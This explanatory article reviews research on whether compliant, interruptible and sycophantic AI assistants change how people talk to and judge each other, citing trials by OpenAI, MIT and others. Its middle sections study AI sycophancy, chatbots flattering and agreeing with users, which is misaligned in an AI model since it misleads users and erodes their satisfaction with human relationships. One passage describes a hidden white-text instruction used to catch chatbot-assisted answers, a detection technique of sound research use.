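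Afterwards, each participant had to reply, without using AI, to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had admitted forgetting an important test before a product release. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and excluded the 19 replies that contained it.

Two raters scored the remaining 151 emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each writer belonged to. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 from people who had praised it. For hostility, the averages were 2.08 and 1.21.

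Because participants were randomly assigned, the instructions probably caused the difference. But Bernays and colleagues reported a difference only between the blame and praise groups, not between either of them and the neutral group, so it is unclear whether blaming ChatGPT made people harsher to Jamie, praising it made them kinder, or both. Bernays and colleagues reported no such effect for people who had expressed anger, which is surprising if hostility in general spills over.

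The participants also went straight from criticizing a machine's work to responding to a person's mistake, so they may have kept up the same tone for a few minutes. Interrupting an assistant is quite different from shaming it, because people mostly interrupt to ask a question or move on, which leaves them with no bad mood to take out on someone else. Shao and colleagues found that users are far more often blunt with AI than rude to it, so an experiment on bluntness would be more informative about ordinary use. To show anything about interrupting, it would also need to use spoken conversation, since people can't interrupt each other by email.

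AI can also affect how people talk to each other when no hostility is involved. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), people answered customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, set to sound either empathic or formal. In a face-to-face interview afterwards, they reused words specific to the version they had worked with, not just words that anyone doing the task would use. In a second experiment, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant and picked up its language in their own conversation, even when they did not trust it much.

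These experiments show that carry-over into speech can happen, but people carried over the AI's side of the conversation. People who copied an assistant that always gives way would interrupt each other less. They would interrupt more only if they carried over their own behavior toward the assistant, as the children did when they said "bungo" to their parents.

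## How attachment to a compliant assistant could change what people expect of each other

An assistant could also change what a user expects of other people without changing how the user behaves. In an invented example, Daniel never interrupts anyone. Most evenings he talks to a voice assistant that stops talking as soon as he speaks. One night his sister tells a long story about work, and Daniel waits for the end, as he always has. A little later they both start talking at once, and she keeps going while he stops. He finds her pushy, though a year ago he wouldn't have minded.

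A count of Daniel's interruptions would show no change. But people maintain the norm against interrupting partly by objecting when someone breaks it, and the objection works because others think it fair. If enough people came to hear "let me finish" as a selfish demand, speakers who said it would get less support.

No known study has tested whether people who use voice assistants grow less tolerant of others who hold the floor. The nearest evidence comes from research on attachment to AI and on AI flattery.

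### A human-like voice

The GPT-4o card's remark about interrupting is part of a longer argument about attachment. OpenAI reasoned that speech may make people more likely to anthropomorphize the model, and that hearing false statements in a convincing human voice may lead them to trust it too much. Users might form social relationships with the model and need people less, whether because they prefer it or because they have nobody else. OpenAI thought this could help lonely people but might affect healthy relationships. It also said that users could become over-reliant on a model that remembers personal details and completes tasks.

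OpenAI did not link attachment to interrupting, but the two could well be connected. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a friend has more reason to compare it with the people in his life than someone who thinks of it as a talking search engine, and he may start to wonder why his other friends take so much more effort.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) offers some support for this. Using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships overall. But the more participants anthropomorphized the chatbot, the more they reported that it had affected their dealings with family and friends. Those who anthropomorphized it more also tended to want social connection more, though they were not lonelier. These findings rest on people's own impressions, and people who tend to see a chatbot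 as human may also tend to think it has changed their lives.

People's conversations with ChatGPT seem to be more emotional in voice than in text. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness or affection in 398,707 conversations. Most classifiers found these signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. However, they found them slightly more often in the older, slower voice mode than in the more lifelike Advanced Voice Mode, and the researchers suggested that people had not yet got used to the new mode. People also choose when to talk and when to type, so they may prefer to use voice for personal topics.

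Among about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, most showed each sign of emotional use rarely or never, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. If only strongly attached users change their expectations, there may be too few of them to shift a shared norm.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The same researchers ran a randomized trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

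The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of the chatbot: text only, a voice with an "engaging" personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. They also assigned participants either personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, practical prompts, such as learning to budget, or conversations about anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

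On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but socialized less. That resembles what OpenAI had predicted in the card, but every group used ChatGPT, so the same might have happened without it.

In the first results, from March 2025, people using either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people using text, after the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. But with long use of the neutral voice, people socialized less and had more problematic use than with text. Neither finding is safe to rely on. In a revision that October, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Adjusting for time is also risky, because the version people receive may affect how long they use it. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

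The remaining finding was that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. Lonely people may have turned to it more, so this does not show that heavy use harmed them. Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences, according to the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

None of the trial's four outcomes measured whether participants interrupted people more, or minded more when people would not give way. The researchers analyzed the text and audio of 31,857 conversations from the trial for emotional cues. They could also have compared how often voice users interrupted in the first week and the fourth, to test whether people interrupt an assistant more as they get used to it. The trial was well suited to this test because nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode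 before. Even with that comparison, the trial could reveal little about years of daily use, because most participants aimed only for the required minimum, which adds up to 140 minutes over the month.

### Being understood without effort

Research on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, comes closer to measuring expectations. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), American adults discussed personal problems by text with versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides.

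People told the researchers that they wanted emotional support and validation much more from those close to them than from AI. But when they talked to the sycophantic version of the AI, they rated it well above the neutral version for both support and validation.

In the third of the five studies, 592 people described a problem and named the friend, partner or relative they would normally take it to. They discussed the problem with one of the two versions, then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26).

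Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups' averages relative to how much individuals' answers vary:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 a small effect. Suppose the answers in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and one person is picked at random from each group. The person who had talked to the sycophantic version would expect more effort than the other about 55% of the time (d = 0.18) and would feel more "talked out" about 57% of the time (d = 0.26). With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

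These were predictions, and the researchers did not check how later conversations went. But Daniel's problem also involves expectations, and in the study a single chat shifted people's expectations slightly.

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic version, the neutral version, a version that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it on topics chosen because uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

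| Measure | Sycophantic compared with neutral | d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| How much better people understood them than the AI did | 0.13 points compared with 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
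| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |

Users whom the AI flattered saw other people as much as before and felt about as well understood by them, but were less satisfied. The smaller gap between how well they felt understood by the AI and by other people statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that effortless understanding can "raise the bar" for human relationships. Daniel's sister would be falling short of a similar standard.

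The difference in satisfaction was only 0.19 points, on a measure that the researchers had registered in advance as exploratory. Comparing the sycophantic version with the neutral one also doesn't show whether flattery lowered people's satisfaction or neutral conversation raised it. A rival explanation is that flattered users come away blaming the other person in a quarrel. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, and one conversation with the sycophantic version did not have that effect.

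The shift towards asking AI for advice was no greater among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI. So what people expect of each other might change among ordinary users, not only among the few who have intensely emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

### Yielding the floor and agreeing

OpenAI called its models deferential because they let users interrupt. Sycophantic models defer in a different way, by agreeing with users. An assistant can stop talking as soon as its user speaks and still tell her she is wrong, or it can flatter her at length while ignoring her attempts to interrupt.

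Ibrahim and colleagues varied only how much their chatbots agreed with users. All the chatbots worked by text, where a user cannot talk over a reply, so stopping when interrupted cannot explain the differences they found. Stopping may also affect people differently from agreement. Sycophancy changed people's satisfaction partly by making them feel understood, and an assistant that breaks off at every "mhmm" may not make them feel that way.

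Still, both kinds of deference spare users some of the work of dealing with people, such as waiting or justifying themselves. Users also like both. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that it gave the most useful advice. Some of Cao and colleagues' participants wanted instant yielding, so a company that builds what its customers prefer could easily end up with an assistant that is sycophantic and yields instantly.

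A voice experiment could separate the effects of yielding and agreeing by giving some people an assistant that stops when interrupted but stays neutral, and others one that agrees with them but finishes its sentences. No one has run this experiment yet, but the sycophancy studies show that an assistant's agreement can change what people expect of each other, which makes it more plausible that yielding could too.

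### "Norm leakage" and "robotoid humanness"

Gu and colleagues treat agreement and deference as parts of one pattern. They use "norm leakage" to mean that people carry habits learned with AI into how they talk to and judge each other. In their account, users discover that terse commands work, and models trained to win approval respond with agreement and deference, which encourages more terse commands. Some users may come to expect other people to be highly capable but have little will of their own, and so find it strange or frustrating when someone resists.

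This is a hypothesis, and the data that Gu and colleagues cite for it come from other researchers' experiments, most of them short. In the most relevant one, by Tey and colleagues, participants chatted with GPT-4, which some believed was an AI and others believed was a person called Alex. Those who believed it was an AI made more demands and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly (d = 0.24). Both groups used the same model, so their beliefs about it must have caused the difference. The result supports the idea that dealing with AI can affect how people judge each other, but participants judged the quality of someone's work, not their manners in conversation.

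Other experiments cited used machines that behaved selfishly, so they are weak evidence about the effects of compliant ones. People cooperated less with each other after playing economic games with bots that had refused to cooperate, and people treated unfairly by an AI became less willing to punish human wrongdoers.

Gu and colleagues base their case for lasting change partly on the OpenAI and MIT trial, but acknowledge that it had no group without AI and so cannot establish a cause. They also accept that some users may practice patience with AI, and that messaging apps already encourage people to be brief and direct. If manners did become curter across society, it would be hard to tell how much assistants had contributed.

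Their design proposals are also untested. They suggest that an assistant should not act subservient when users give blunt commands, and should answer demeaning ones calmly but firmly. It should point out uncivil requests, be respectful without flattering, and make clear that it is a machine, perhaps by using a voice that does not sound human. They do not propose that it should ever keep talking when a user interrupts.

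These ideas are in some tension, because an assistant that stands up for itself would teach users habits worth carrying over to conversations with people, while an obviously artificial voice would discourage them from carrying any habits over. If the artificial voice succeeded, the assistant's deference would matter much less.

Selcen Ozturkcan of Linnaeus University and colleagues describe a related idea, "robotoid humanness", in a theoretical paper published in *AI & Society* in 2026. They argue that customer-service robots imitate people, that people instinctively mirror the robots, and that with repetition this changes how people see themselves. The team ran no tests on people, as ScienceAlert pointed out, although an announcement from the University of Birmingham, where one co-author works, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, says the research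 "has found" such effects. IBM's *Are you starting to sound like the chatbots you talk to?* (2026) calls robotoid humanness "just a hypothesis", though one with testable propositions.

The paper notes that other people often react in ways we do not expect or control, whereas a machine tends to affirm us. Someone used to the machine might find people's reactions harder to take.

### What OpenAI tests now

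OpenAI said in the 2024 card that it would study emotional reliance further, and it now tests new voice models for it. For the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), it built a test from recordings that users had agreed to share, choosing cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally. On emotional reliance, the older model scored 0.88 and the full-duplex GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 (higher is better), but the difference was not statistically significant. Because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, the scores do not show how often either model responds badly in ordinary use. On a second test, which used artificially generated prompts, the new models did at least as well as the old ones in every category.

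Testers inside and outside OpenAI also tried to make the models misbehave. Their early findings led the company to prioritize emotional reliance, among other risks, and it reported that its fixes still worked in later rounds of testing. Automated checks during users' conversations can steer or interrupt a reply or play a spoken safety message. In higher-risk cases, they can end the conversation, and the user cannot continue it by talking over the assistant.

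OpenAI reported no test of conversational norms. Its safety tests check whether a model's responses are safe, and an assistant that stops whenever its user speaks can pass them. Testing how the model takes turns would not be enough either, because the concern is how the assistant affects its users. OpenAI would need to follow people over time, as it did with MIT, and find out how they treat others who don't stop talking when interrupted.
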